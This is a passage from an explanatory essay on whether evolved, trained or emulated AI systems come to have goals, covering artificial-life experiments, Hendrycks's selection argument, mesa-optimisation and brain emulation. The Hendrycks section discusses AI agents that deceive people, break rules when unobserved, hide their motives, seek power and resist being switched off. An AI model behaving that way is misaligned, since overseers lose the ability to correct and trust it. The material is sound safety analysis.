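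The agents needed water, energy and a material called biomass. They could move, rest, eat and, in some versions, attack. An agent with enough resources could also reproduce by making a mutated copy of itself. When an agent died, whatever it was carrying stayed on the ground.

In one kind of world, land lay beside an ocean. Agents on land soon died of thirst, while those in the water multiplied. Some of the agents in the water wandered ashore, failed to find their way back and died, and each death moved biomass from the water to the land. In a typical run without a compass, this transfer gradually starved the whole population, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps.

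Agents with a sense of direction could avoid this. In a similar run with a compass, some began at around 150,000 steps to travel inland, collect biomass and return to the water, and within another 50,000 steps they had cleared the beach. Bejjani and his co-authors call this mining, and they counted it whenever the free biomass on land fell by at least 10% from its peak. They ran each world size four times, for up to 2 million steps:

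| World size | Starting population | Mining with compass | Extinct with compass | Mining without compass | Extinct without compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

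Mining evolved in all four worlds of 512 by 512 squares, but only unreliably across 64 worlds of 128 by 128, even though the total area was the same. A larger population produces more mutations and is less likely to die out before a useful one appears. In a large world, a locally successful variant also takes longer to replace all the others, which leaves more time for alternatives to develop.

Vision affected how agents fed and fought. In ocean worlds of 512 by 512 squares, agents that could see the surrounding 7 by 7 squares reached an average population of about 16,300, compared with 7,300 for blind agents. Moving made up 26% of their actions, compared with 42% for blind agents. They also attacked less often, but killed about 0.75 agents per attack, roughly twice as many as blind agents did. Agents that could see only 3 by 3 squares behaved much like blind agents.

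The researchers set no objective, but they decided that agents without resources would die, and they provided ready-made actions for eating and reproducing. Evolution produced the timing and combination of those actions. In the behavioural sense, the miners have the goal of collecting biomass and returning to water, and attributing this goal to them predicts their journeys well.

It is much less clear that they have the goal in the mechanistic sense. The networks have no memory, so a miner cannot remember the sea or a plan. It can sense how much water it is carrying and which way it is facing. A rule such as "face inland when carrying plenty of water and face the sea when running low" might produce the whole journey. The results from other terrains support this explanation. Mining evolved in every run on an island and on an isthmus, where walking straight east or west always leads to water.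 Around a lake, where no single direction leads to water from everywhere, two of the four populations died out.

One could test the explanation by moving some miners to a mirror-image world with the sea on the other side. If they follow a compass rule, they will walk away from the water and die. Bejjani and colleagues didn't run a test like this, because they were studying which behaviours emerge and under what conditions, not what happens inside the agents.

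### Did evolution produce any planners?

Simulated agents should be much easier to test for goals than rats, because researchers can make a thousand copies of the same agent, put each in a slightly different world, and change one connection at a time to see what effect it has. But most of these researchers, other than Albantakis, measured only behaviour or the strength of evolved drives and rewards.

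Even so, we can partly predict from the designs how the agents would respond if an outcome lost its value. Burtsev's agents, the animats and the Kempner agents cannot learn during their lives, so they could not discover that a food had become harmful and stop seeking it. They might stop eating when full, but a direct connection from the energy or stomach reading to the eating action would be enough for that. Kanagawa and Doya's prey can learn, but they have no model of the world to plan with, so they would probably fail the devaluation test, like the reward-learning programs that Spurrett describes.

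If someone set the reward for eating to a large negative number, the next plan Singh's worm-hunting bird calculated would avoid eating. But the researchers wrote the planning procedure and used the search only to choose what the bird would plan for. In these experiments, selection never built a planner from parts that could not already plan.

This is only weak evidence that evolution inside a computer could not do so. Most of these worlds posed only a few kinds of problem, which fixed responses could handle, and according to the theory, selection will not favour planning in such worlds. The agents' brains were also very simple. The animats' brains had at most eight elements, and a typical Kempner network had about 22,000 adjustable numbers and no memory.

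None of the systems comes close to general intelligence. A perfect animat can play one game, and a miner can exploit one kind of landscape. The largest Kempner runs took about 14 hours on a single graphics processor, which is negligible compared with the computing needed to evolve human-level intelligence. Walsman hopes that larger simulations will produce something like an octopus or a bird. He says it is not yet known whether this would take an enormous world or a small, well-designed one. Such an animal would be a much better test, since fixed responses could hardly account for everything it does.

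## Can a search directed by people create goals nobody asked for?

The agents in the Kempner worlds die when they run out of water, whether or not anyone wants them to. But in most AI development, people decide which systems to keep, copy and sell, so results about natural selection may not carry over. Wolves and spaniels have the same ancestors, for example, but breeders selected spaniels for traits that would be useless or fatal in the wild.

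### Would competition select for selfish AI?

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that natural selection will shape AI even though people build it. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems seem to meet all three. Companies offer many different models, new versions reuse the code and data of old ones, and customers adopt some models far more than others.

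None of these conditions mentions genes. Neither does the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change that Hendrycks cites:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z measures a trait in one variant, w is the number of copies that variant leaves, and w̄ is the average number of copies. Cov(w, z) is positive when variants with more of the trait leave more copies. The last term, where E is an average, covers changes during copying.

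Suppose half of all AI assistants keep to a spending limit (z = 0) and half break it when nobody is checking (z = 1). Businesses make three exact copies of each rule-breaker and one of each rule-keeper. The average number of copies, w̄, is then 2, and the covariance between the number of copies and z is 0.5. The share of rule-breakers therefore rises by 0.5/2 = 0.25, from 50% to 75%.

Hendrycks expects competition between companies to produce agents with goals nobody asked for, because an agent with weaker constraints has more options. A company that tells its agent never to break the law may lose business to one that only tells its agent not to get caught. Companies that check every decision their agents make may also lose to those that stop checking. He predicts that the most successful agents will deceive people, seek power and try to stay in operation.

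Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system at others' expense, whether or not the system intends to spread. His argument is therefore mainly about goals in the behavioural sense. A program that spreads because it replaces human workers would count as selfish even if nothing inside it represented its own spread.

### Selection by breeders

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. They use Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. These include how accurately traits are copied, how gradually success changes with small variations, and how much variants inherit from a few parents. AI development is a borderline case on some of these dimensions because companies borrow ideas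 from competitors and engineers can replace an entire design at once.

For Boudry and Friederich, the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. They compare AI to domesticated animals, whose reproduction people control. Breeders have killed dogs that attacked people or kept them from reproducing, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Such breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions.

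If auditors intervene so that the invented assistants that keep the rules leave three copies each and those that break them leave one, the covariance becomes −0.5 and the share of rule-breakers falls to 25%. The Price equation holds in both cases, so we cannot use it to predict which way selection will go.

Boudry and Friederich accept that domesticated systems can be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. But they don't think market competition always rewards danger. Air travel and nuclear power became safer despite commercial and national rivalry, partly because of regulation and, for airlines, the need to keep passengers' trust. They acknowledge that AI has a much wider range of uses, which makes its failures harder to anticipate, and that its makers understand less about how it works. They compare this to plant breeding before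 modern genetics, when a new potato variety might turn out to be poisonous.

Their reply shows that Lewontin's conditions don't guarantee selfishness. Hendrycks also needs to show that the people who select AI systems will reward selfish behaviour or fail to prevent it. His reasons for expecting this are claims about markets and oversight, which biology can't settle.

Directed selection can still go wrong when people cannot observe the trait they care about. Hendrycks notes that a system may spread because it appears useful, even if it isn't. Suppose a rule-breaking assistant is copied three times if nobody catches it and never if somebody does, while a rule-keeping assistant is always copied once. Rule-breakers will become more common unless inspectors catch at least two thirds of them.

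An AI that understood the selection process might also hide its motives. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already have to be selfish, so the argument seems circular. This is a good reply to the claim that selection gradually produces selfishness. But an unwanted goal could come from training, and they set aside deception that doesn't involve a gradual build-up. They also leave out the argument that almost any goal gives a system a reason to preserve itself.

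They agree with Hendrycks about systems that "go feral", copying themselves and competing for resources without human supervision. Many generations of such competition could well produce agents that seek dominance and resist being switched off. Even then, they add, very intelligent systems might plan their own development, so blind selection would no longer direct it.

Domestication shows that breeders can change what an animal wants, but not whether they could produce an intelligent animal that wants nothing. Dogs came from wolves, which already had wants, and a trainer relies on a dog's wants when rewarding it with food. An evolutionary search or a training run can instead start from random connections. Whether goals then appear depends on whether having them is a good way to pass the test and whether the search can find that solution.

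### How a search can find another search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a common account of how this might happen. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. A trained network may likewise do well without searching.

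Sometimes, though, the best network a training process can find is one that itself searches through options, as a chess engine does. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser, from the Greek for "below", because it is an optimiser produced by another optimiser. It has a goal in the mechanistic sense, though nobody wrote it down.

They argue that varied tasks favour this result. Training can either prepare good responses in advance or produce a network that works out a response when it meets a problem. They express the choice with a simple model:

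x\* = arg max over x of [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ]

P is the total optimisation that training can do, measured in bits, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. N is the number of environments, each of which requires completely different behaviour. Producing a network that does x bits of its own search takes f(x) bits of training. The remaining P − f(x) bits go into prepared responses and are divided among the N environments, whereas the network can use all x bits of its own search in every environment.

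To see the effect, let P be 100 and f(x) be x², which are invented values. The best x is then N/2, as long as the training budget covers it:

| Number of environments | Best amount of internal search | Optimisation per environment | Without internal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

Internal search makes almost no difference with two environments, but with twenty it doubles the total, and the whole training budget goes into producing that search. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For instance, real tasks have a lot in common, so one prepared response can often help with several.

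Pressure towards simplicity could have the same effect. A list of every turn in a long maze takes more space than a general method for solving mazes, so a training process that prefers short programs might find the general method even if it used only one maze. Memory should also help, because it lets a network build on intermediate results. Predicting people might encourage internal search too, since people often search for ways to reach their own goals. But penalising slow responses should favour fixed rules, as should training each system for one narrow task.

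A training process may also fail to find a mesa-optimiser that would perform well. Evolutionary search and gradient descent usually proceed through small improvements, and a partly formed planning procedure may not improve performance at all. This may be another reason the artificial-life experiments didn't produce planners from simpler parts.

These conditions resemble the ones under which natural selection should favour planning, and people can control some of them. A company that wants many narrow tools can restrict their training, but this is harder when the aim is general intelligence.

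### Why contraception is the standard example

Creatures selected for eating green food might come to seek green things instead. Hubinger and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent gets a reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek red things rather than doors. In a maze with blue doors and other red objects, it would then go to the red objects, and it might be very good at reaching them.

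Human evolution is a real example. Selection favoured a desire for sex because sex often led to pregnancy, but contraception lets people satisfy the desire without having children. Many people who use it know that evolution selected their ancestors for reproduction, but this knowledge gives them no reason to want more children. The example is popular because it shows that a highly intelligent system can understand what it was selected for without adopting that as its goal.

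Contraception doesn't always reduce reproductive success, since parents who space out births may raise more surviving children. Hubinger and colleagues use the clearer example of deciding not to have children at all. They offer their comparison with evolution mainly as an illustration and warn that it would not hold up under intense scrutiny.

Evolution selected humans for reproduction, but many use contraception to avoid it. Selection can change human desires only over many generations, and effective contraception is recent. By contrast, an AI developer who discovers that an agent pursues red objects instead of doors can repaint the doors and train it again. Contraception therefore shows that a search can produce a goal other than the one it selected for, but not how often this will happen when people are watching for it.

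### Is evolution the wrong model of AI development?

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues, in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, that people are unlikely to create general AI the way evolution created human intelligence. He defines the analogy by three features: an outer process searches for an inner program, the search does most of the design work, and the inner program is generally intelligent without the outer process running. He expects the development of general AI to have at most two of these.

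Byrnes prefers to compare a genome to the code that engineers write. The code sets up a learning algorithm, much as a genome sets up a brain that can learn. Training corresponds to learning during one animal's life, and the trained system corresponds to an adult. In this comparison, the engineers take the place of evolution.

The distinction affects where goals come from. Evolution had to produce both a way of learning and a set of rewards, such as pleasure in eating. An automated search that did the same would probably produce a tangled system whose makers didn't know how it learned or what it found rewarding. Byrnes thinks engineers are much more likely to write a learning algorithm themselves and attach a reward function they choose, adjusting it by trial and error.

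He argues partly from history. The Wright brothers took ideas from soaring birds but didn't breed flying machines, and people also designed the best-known learning algorithms. He adds that automated search suits programs that are complicated but quick to run, such as image classifiers, which have to capture countless details of how things look. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles but may need weeks on a supercomputer, so testing millions of them would take an enormous amount of computing.

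Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes the related objection that animals in one generation perform billions of learning steps but lose what they learned when they die, while evolution only slightly changes the balance of inherited traits. Gradient descent, by contrast, stores the results of each step directly in the network's weights.

These are strong reasons not to predict an AI's particular desires from human evolution. Language models partly fit Byrnes's account, since people wrote the training algorithm and chose what it rewards. They also partly fit the pattern he considered unlikely, because a trained model can learn a new task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Byrnes acknowledged a limited version of this in GPT-3, but doubted that such learning would be enough for general intelligence.

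Byrnes's argument gives little reason to expect general AI without goals. He thinks people will build a system that predicts the future and takes actions that tend to bring high rewards, so it would be goal-directed by design. Choosing the reward doesn't determine what the system will come to want, and Byrnes says both of his scenarios involve very difficult problems of this kind. A person can refuse a drug because they expect to enjoy it and don't want to become addicted, which suggests that a learner can want something other than what its reward system would reinforce.

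### Planning inside a Sokoban player

Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisers mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019. The best direct evidence for them so far comes from a fairly small network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

Guez and colleagues introduced this type of network in *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019). It learned through reinforcement learning, with rewards of 10 for completing a level and 1 for getting a box onto a target, and small penalties for wasting time. "Model-free" means that nobody gave it a model of the game or a planning procedure. It has memory and runs its three layers three times before every move.

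The trained network behaves as if it plans, solving more levels when researchers give it extra time to compute before its first move. Taufeeque and colleagues found in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) that this effect appeared within the first 70 million steps of training. But the effect could have another explanation, so researchers had to examine the network's internal activity.

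In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read two predictions from that activity. For each square, one probe predicted whether the player would next step onto it and from which direction, and the other predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activity than with the visible board alone. Together, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, and these routes became more accurate when the network had extra time.

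The researchers then tried to change the routes. They built 200 levels in which the player could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push a box along either a short or a long path. The network normally took the short path. They altered its activity to mark the short path as unused and to point the first step towards the long one. In the layer where this worked best, the network completed the level by the long path 98.8% of the time for walking and 80.6% for pushing. Random alterations of similar size succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. This is good evidence that the network uses the routes to choose its moves.

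In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the method in a similar network. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, or channels, each laid out like the board, and they found 59 that store future movements. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means a box there will be pushed right.

The network starts a route at both ends, near the box and near the target, and its connections extend each part a few squares at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and removes it so that another can form. When two routes compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

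When the researchers stopped the 59 channels from carrying information from one step to the next, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Blocking a random 37 of the 59 still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. Their account also let them extend the network's abilities. It had trained only on 10 by 10 boards, but it solved a 40 by 40 board after they made the connections that extend routes 1.4 times as strong. They found the same main mechanisms in four other separately trained networks.

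Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimisers exist and that this network is one. They also find a small difference between its internal values and its reward. Training penalised every step, but the activity that represents a route does not measure the route's length. The network usually takes shorter routes because they connect first, and the researchers could use this to make it choose a longer one.

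It may not fully meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because it doesn't seem to score complete plans against a separate objective. But it represents future events, revises routes that won't work and acts on the result, so it is goal-directed in the mechanistic sense within a level. It is also much better evidence of a learned planner than anything from the artificial-life experiments. Training built the planner from parts that had no planning procedure.

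This is not evidence of lasting goals. Each level is a separate problem, and the reward in one doesn't depend on what happens in the next. Aims such as getting easier puzzles or staying switched on would not help the network, and the researchers found no sign of any. The network can change its route but not what it is trying to achieve. Its weights no longer change after training, so if completing a level became harmful, it would presumably go on completing levels. Rats that stopped pressing a lever for food they had learned to dislike were more flexible in that respect.

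The result may also depend on the task and the design of the network. Sokoban is played on a grid, and the network's memory has the same layout. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man and in a different type of network, but they say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Does it matter which search people use?

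Reinforcement learning with gradient descent produced the Sokoban planners, and an evolutionary method might have a different result. Such methods are no longer limited to tiny networks. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports the first successful use of evolution strategies to adjust every parameter in language models that have billions of them. It presents the method as an alternative to reinforcement learning for the later stage of training, when developers adapt a model to particular tasks.

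Like other evolutionary searches, a typical evolution strategy scores many randomly changed copies of a network. But instead of keeping the best copies, it combines all the changes, giving more influence to the ones that scored well:

new w = w + (α / (nσ)) × Σ F(w + σεᵢ) × εᵢ

Here n is the number of copies, εᵢ is the random change in copy i, σ sets the size of the changes, F is the score, and α is the step size.

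We can compare this with gradient descent on the one-weight network from earlier. The weight starts at 1, the output is 2w, the correct output is 6, and the score is minus the squared error. Suppose n is 2 and the two copies have weights of 1.1 and 0.9. Their scores are −14.44 and −17.64. With σ = 0.1, the estimated slope is (−14.44 + 17.64)/0.2 = 16. A step size of 0.05 then raises the weight to 1.8, as gradient descent did.

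The match is exact only because the example is simple and the two changes are equal and opposite. With billions of weights and random changes, the estimate is much noisier. But the method still changes the network in small steps towards higher scores, so replacing gradient descent with evolution strategies doesn't by itself recreate the conditions of natural selection. The copies don't compete for food or need to survive, and people still choose the score.

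The methods could nevertheless lead to different goals. An evolution strategy scores a network partly by how well slightly altered copies of it perform, so it should favour solutions that tolerate small changes. If two internal goals score equally well in training, the one that better tolerates such changes might be more likely to emerge. Qiu and colleagues' main result is about whether the method works on large models, not which goals the resulting models have. They also started with models already trained on a great deal of human text, so those models may already have had goals, or knowledge of goals, before the evolution began.

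The choice of tasks, the score and the starting network probably matter more than the choice between these methods.

### Would competition replace the goals that training produced?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an April 2026 LessWrong post, argues that selection would also affect which goals last. It disputes a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The post accepts that a brilliant machine devoted to making paperclips could exist, but argues that we shouldn't expect a system to keep such a narrow goal if it reflects on itself, improves itself and competes with others.

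The post mainly argues that a narrow goal puts a machine at a disadvantage. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would have to keep redefining "paperclip" as its understanding of physics changed, and it would have to reject changes to its motives that made it more effective. A competitor that valued intelligence and keeping its options open would avoid both problems. The post therefore predicts that competition will favour systems that pursue greater intelligence for its own sake, though it does not predict that they will be kind to people.

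A paperclip maker can pursue intelligence too, because intelligence helps it make paperclips. The post accepts this objection but argues that even a slight disadvantage from a narrow goal could matter under selection. If a narrow goal made an agent's growth factor 1% smaller than a rival's each round, and both started at the same size, the agent would be about 90% as large as the rival after 10 rounds and less than 1% as large after 500. The argument therefore works only if the disadvantage is real and the competition is long. The post doesn't measure the disadvantage, and it acknowledges that a system with a narrow goal might win early and prevent further competition. It responds that keeping control forever would itself require great intelligence, but this doesn't show that the winner would change its goal.

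The post also points to humans, who invent birth control, build monasteries and study abstract mathematics. It suggests that a drive to explore the next valley grew into an interest in the cosmos. This is reasonable evidence that intelligence can broaden a creature's goals, but weaker evidence that selection will determine them, since monks and childless mathematicians pursue aims that don't help them reproduce. One reader objected that ants are very successful without much intelligence, and that large numbers of simple, quickly copied programs might do better than a few brilliant ones.

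If people continue to decide which systems to copy, Boudry and Friederich's point about domestication also applies here, because developers could keep a system because its goals were narrow. The post lists results that would count against its view, such as increasingly capable models keeping their exact training goals as their understanding of the world changes. Its argument starts with agents that already have goals, so it bears on how learned goals might change but gives no independent reason to expect a system without goals to develop them.

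## Would a brain copied in whole or in part have goals?

A brain copy starts from an animal or person that already has goals, unlike an evolutionary search or a training run, so the main question is whether the copying would remove or change those goals.

### What a whole copy would keep

Suppose technicians emulate the brain of a novelist who wants to finish a book and see her daughter. Both wants depend on the state of her brain. If the emulation reproduces how that state leads to her thoughts and choices, it will also want to finish the book and see the daughter. It will respond to outcomes as she would, so if her publisher went bankrupt, it would look for another.

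This follows from what emulation means. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from simulation. An emulation matches a system's behavior by reproducing the internal causes of that behavior, at some chosen level of detail, while a simulation matches the behavior by any means that works. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. It might also describe the writer's ambitions well without having inherited them.

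It is hard to know how much detail an emulation needs. *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, a discussion among researchers about a plan to emulate humans, includes an argument for leaving out much of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so single neurons must respond even faster. In that time, chemicals can diffuse across the tiny gap at a synapse but not much further, so everything else that matters for thinking must be electrical and take place at cell membranes. A wiring diagram would still not be enough, because membranes contain many kinds of protein that affect how a neuron responds. One participant put the chance that these proteins would be a serious obstacle at about 70%, and the chance that glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, would be one at about 30%.

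This argument is about the speed of thought, but many motives develop much more slowly. Hunger builds up over hours, partly through hormones. A model that contained only the fast processes might do mental arithmetic exactly as the novelist did but never get hungry, tired or bored. An emulation could therefore be detailed enough to reproduce someone's intelligence but not all of their motives.

A copied brain would also lack a body unless its makers supplied one, but it might still have wants that depend on the body. Fat tissue releases the hormone leptin, and the brain treats a very low level of it as a sign of starvation. In 1999, Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues described a nine-year-old girl whose body made no working leptin. She was constantly hungry and weighed 94 kg. She lost about 16 kg during a year of leptin injections. An emulation that received no leptin signal might likewise feel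 starved however much simulated food it ate.

Steven Byrnes points out in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* that programmers could add virtual hormones and a virtual body. He doubts that intelligence requires a complete physical body, citing Christopher Nolan, an acclaimed author and poet who had quadriplegia all his life. Nolan's career also suggests that a person can develop long-term aims with very little control over their body.

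The owners of an emulation could also change its motives after the copying, without understanding the brain. They could run an evolutionary search on copies of the novelist, keeping the ten in every thousand that wrote the most pages per day. Some of those ten might concentrate better, while others might have stopped caring about the daughter, and the owners could not tell which from the page count. After many rounds, the emulation might have goals that neither the novelist nor the owners chose.

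### What researchers had emulated by late 2026

Nobody had emulated a human or mouse brain by October 2026. The best models covered much smaller nervous systems or small patches of larger ones:

| Animal | Neurons in the brain or nervous system | Neurons in the model | What the model reproduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | 136 | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
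| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Over 127,400 | Activity in the circuits for feeding and for grooming the antennae |
| Mouse | About 70 million | About 52,000 in detail, plus 179,000 simplified | Responses of one patch of visual cortex to moving stripes |

The worm model, BAAIWorm, controls a simulated body with 96 muscles. Its movements change what it senses, which affects its next movements. Removing the connections between its neurons left it unable to move forward properly. But those connections do not change as the model crawls, so it couldn't learn, as real worms can, to avoid a smell that has accompanied something harmful.

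In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built the fly model from a complete wiring diagram. They adjusted only one number, the strength of each synapse, which they assumed was the same throughout the brain. They set it so that stimulating the neurons that sense sugar 100 times a second made a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. The model then correctly predicted 91% of 164 experimental results, such as which neurons a fly needs in order to start feeding.

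This was an impressive result for such a simple model, but it doesn't show that the model wants sugar. All its neurons are silent until something stimulates them. Its dopamine neurons only excite their neighbours, whereas in a real fly dopamine also changes how other neurons respond and what the fly learns. A fly that has just eaten is less likely to extend its mouthparts for sugar. The model has no state that corresponds to being full, so it would respond the same way every time.

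The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* later reported that the company Eon Systems had connected a version of this model to a virtual body, but had not released the code for the connection. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* describes a video in which the virtual fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl. One system produced all these behaviours, but the demonstration did not require the fly to change its behaviour when an outcome lost its value.

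In September 2026, videos appeared online of a virtual fly brain playing computer games and trading cryptocurrency. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) replied that nobody had uploaded a fly. He found that most of the demonstrations whose code he could examine lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the Beat Saber demonstration said it was trained too closely on a single song, did not work on others and made little use of the fly's vision.

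The mouse model contains less than half a percent of the mouse's neurons, all from an area that processes vision. Another group trained an artificial network on 900 minutes of recordings from about 67,000 neurons in the visual cortex, and the network could predict those neurons' responses to new films. This network is closer to a simulation by Zanichelli and colleagues' definition, because it copies what the neurons do and not how they are connected. We do not expect either model to have goals, because neither includes the brain structures that drive motivation.

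Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, says there is still no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons. Hunger and similar states may be especially hard to reproduce because they depend on neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. Zanichelli and colleagues report that neuromodulators are harder to record than electrical activity, and that no worm simulation includes neuropeptides, a large family of them. Experimenters have measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs of neurons in the worm's head, and found that the signals often did not follow the wiring diagram, because some travel outside the synapses. None of the models in the table changes its behaviour when an outcome loses its value. But the models leave out much of what makes a hungry animal act differently from a full one, so this is weak evidence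 about how a faithful emulation would behave.

### Hawkins's argument for a cortex without wants

A partial emulation seems more likely to lack goals, particularly if it includes only the neocortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which handles perception, language and planning. Jeff Hawkins, who founded the neuroscience company Numenta, argues in *A Thousand Brains* (2021) that such a system would model the world without wanting anything.

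The neocortex has much the same structure everywhere, which Hawkins takes as evidence that all of it uses the same learning method, whether a given part deals with sight, touch or language. In his account, this method builds models of objects and ideas by combining sensation with movement. Hunger, fear and sexual desire come from older parts of the brain, which animals had before they evolved a neocortex. He concludes that someone who reproduced only the cortical method would get the models without the drives. He compares such a model to a map, which has no goal of its own but can help a general plan an attack or a trader plan a journey.

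Hawkins thinks a useful machine would also need some form of body and some goals, but that its designers could choose the goals. In his view, it would not want to survive or dominate people unless somebody gave it those goals.

Leaving out the older structures would save very little computing. About 16 billion of the 86 billion neurons in a human brain are in the cerebral cortex, and about 69 billion are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement. The rest of the brain, including the structures most involved in motivation, has fewer than a billion. The reason for leaving these structures out would have to be that they were hard to copy, or that people wanted a system without drives.

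### Byrnes's reply

Byrnes agrees with much of this. He divides the brain into a learning part, which includes the cortex, and a steering part, which consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. In his view, the cortex starts life with no useful knowledge and learns from experience. The steering part contains inherited circuits that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. He thinks all human desires, including those for friendship and justice, ultimately come from these circuits.

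One of his reasons is that researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting, and he expects the same in humans. He also thinks that facts about the world cannot by themselves imply what anyone ought to do, so a cortex that only learned to predict its senses would have no basis for wanting one thing over another. He gives the example of MuZero, an AI program that learns to play games through planning and reward, and says it would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero.

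Byrnes and Hawkins broadly agree about where wants come from, but they disagree about how much a cortex could do without them. Hawkins thinks the model of the world is the intelligence, and a designer adds the goals. Byrnes thinks the brain needs reward to become competent, because it has to learn what to look at, what to try and what to think about next.

For example, John Morton and Mark Johnson proposed in 1991 that structures below the cortex make newborn babies turn towards anything that resembles a face. The babies then see many faces, and the cortex learns to tell them apart. If this is right, an older part of the brain selects the cortex's training data. A cortex without that part would have to learn from whatever input it happened to get.

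Choosing what to think about raises a similar problem. Suppose a mathematician is looking for a six-step proof, with ten plausible ideas at each step and only one that works. That makes a million possible sequences of ideas, so a system that treated every idea as equally promising would almost never find the proof. A sense of which lines of thought are promising can greatly reduce the number to try, and according to Byrnes, people learn that sense from reward.

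The MuZero example is weaker support for this part of the argument. MuZero's model of a game is trained to predict rewards and good moves, not everything that happens in the game, so it would learn little without reward. A cortex that learns by predicting its senses could still learn. Language models also acquired a great deal of knowledge by predicting text, but people had already done the exploring by deciding what to investigate and which ideas to write down. A cortex trained on their records might therefore become knowledgeable without wants of its own, though it might be much worse at making new discoveries.

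Designers could also reward a bare cortex for finding things out. This might solve the problem of exploration, but it would give the system a goal, though a narrow one. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the simulated bird that ate the most worms got most of its reward from doing things it had not done recently.

Byrnes notes that many evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, think people inherit specialised mechanisms in the cortex, so it does not learn from scratch. If they are right, a copied cortex might have some built-in human tendencies, and both Byrnes and Hawkins would be underestimating what it contained.

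### People who can think but start nothing

Brain damage provides some evidence about how much motivation a person can lose while remaining intelligent. In 1984, the neurologist Dominique Laplane and colleagues described three patients who had recovered from poisoning. They did almost nothing when left alone, but became active when someone prompted them. Their intellectual abilities were normal, and they could move normally or nearly so. Scans showed damage on both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. Laplane and his colleague Bruno Dubois later called the condition auto-activation deficit. Patients often say that their minds are empty when nobody is talking to them.

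In 2008, Liane Schmidt and colleagues tested whether such patients could still recognize the value of a reward. Thirteen patients squeezed a handgrip. When told how hard to squeeze, they adjusted their force about as well as 13 people with Parkinson's disease. When they could win money by squeezing harder, they did not squeeze harder for larger sums, though the Parkinson's patients did. Yet their skin conductance, a measure of emotional response, still varied with the amount of money. The patients seemed to register the value of the reward, but it no longer affected their effort.

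This is the best human evidence that a brain can reason without pursuing aims of its own. It fits Hawkins's picture in one respect, because the patients kept their knowledge and ability to solve problems after losing most of their motivation. They could also briefly pursue a goal that somebody else gave them. In the mechanistic sense, a patient who works out a puzzle on request is probably goal-directed until the puzzle is finished. The patients mainly lacked long-term goals and the tendency to adopt new ones.

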